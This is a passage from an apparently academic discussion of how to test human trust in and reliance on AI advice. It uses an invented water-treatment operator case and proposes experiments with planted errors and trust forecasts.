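Another reply is that outcome scores need ground truth. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. If someone asks a chatbot whether to move closer to an ailing parent, a tester can't mark the decision right or wrong, but can still ask how much the person trusts the advice and why.

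That reply only partly succeeds, because without a correct answer the tester also can't tell whether the person's trust is calibrated. A trust rating could show that people trust one chatbot more than another on family matters, but not which one deserves more trust. The lack of ground truth is therefore a reason not to make calibrated trust the goal for every task, as Benk and Sokol argue, and also a reason not to score everything by outcomes.

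Razin and Alexander cite the Patriot shootdowns as an example of what can happen when testers don't account for trust. The shootdowns are a better argument for testing how people respond to planted errors than for measuring trust. When a safety test has a known correct answer, it makes sense to base the pass mark on what people do and use the trust measure to help explain failures.

### An operator whose system has not yet failed

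Suppose an operator at a water treatment plant has followed all 300 recommendations from a program that sets the chlorine dose, and all were right. The operator's accuracy is perfect, but their over-reliance rate is undefined (0/0) because there was no wrong advice to follow. Raees and Papangelis say that people who follow everything an accurate system suggests are merely complying with it, not relying on it appropriately. That may be unfair to this operator, who could have carefully checked every dose and still have the same record.

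Even a record of 300 successes in a row doesn't show that the operator can safely stop checking the program, because its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. Walker et al. (2023) write that people should in theory always trust a system that never fails, but that perfect reliability isn't feasible in complex systems.

The table applies each position to this plant, which is an invented case.

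| Position | What the tester would measure | What would be a bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Drop trust and score reliance | Whether the operator rejects one wrong dose, planted after the error-free run | Accepting it |
| Calibrate trust | How many of the next 1,000 doses the operator expects to be right, in normal conditions and after a flood | Expecting all 1,000 to be right after a flood, when tests suggest 900 |
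| Benk and Sokol | Whether the operator considers other responses, such as closing the intake | Adjusting the dose when the river contains a chemical that chlorine can't remove |
| Ryan | How reliable the program is, and who answers for its errors | Nobody at the plant or the developer being responsible |
| Nguyen | Whether the operator still questions each dose before accepting it | Accepting doses without looking at the water readings |

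Planting an error gives the most direct evidence about safety, but it yields only one result per operator. A forecast is available at any time and would be worth collecting if it helped predict which operators will miss the error.

To find out, an experimenter could have 200 operators work through an error-free run, record how often each one checks the readings, ask each to forecast the number of errors in the next 1,000 doses, and then plant one wrong dose. Suppose 100 operators forecast no errors, and 30 of them catch the planted one. Of the 100 who forecast some errors, 60 catch it. The gap is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13. If the gap disappeared among operators who had checked equally often, testers could record checking and drop the forecast. If it remained, the forecast would help predict who misses errors, beyond what checking alone predicts. *Adjust for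 Trust* sets out a similar test of whether the trust people report after one decision predicts whether they switch to the AI's answer in the next.

Researchers could also test the replies. To find out whether trust predicts adoption, they could ask people how much they trust a system before its release and see who has chosen to use it six months later. If those who distrusted it were as likely to use it as those who trusted it, there would be little reason to ask about trust. To find out whether trust explains failures, they could take operators who missed an error and give half a remedy based on their answers about trust and the other half a remedy chosen at random. If both groups improved equally, the answers would not have helped in choosing a remedy.

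Testing Benk and Sokol's position would take a different comparison, using emergencies that the program's designers didn't foresee. Half of the operators would use a program that recommends a dose, and the other half would use one that first asks what has changed at the plant and what they most need to protect. Experienced engineers would then judge the decisions without knowing which program each operator had used. If they rated the two groups' decisions about the same, there would be much less reason to redesign tests around the structure of a decision.
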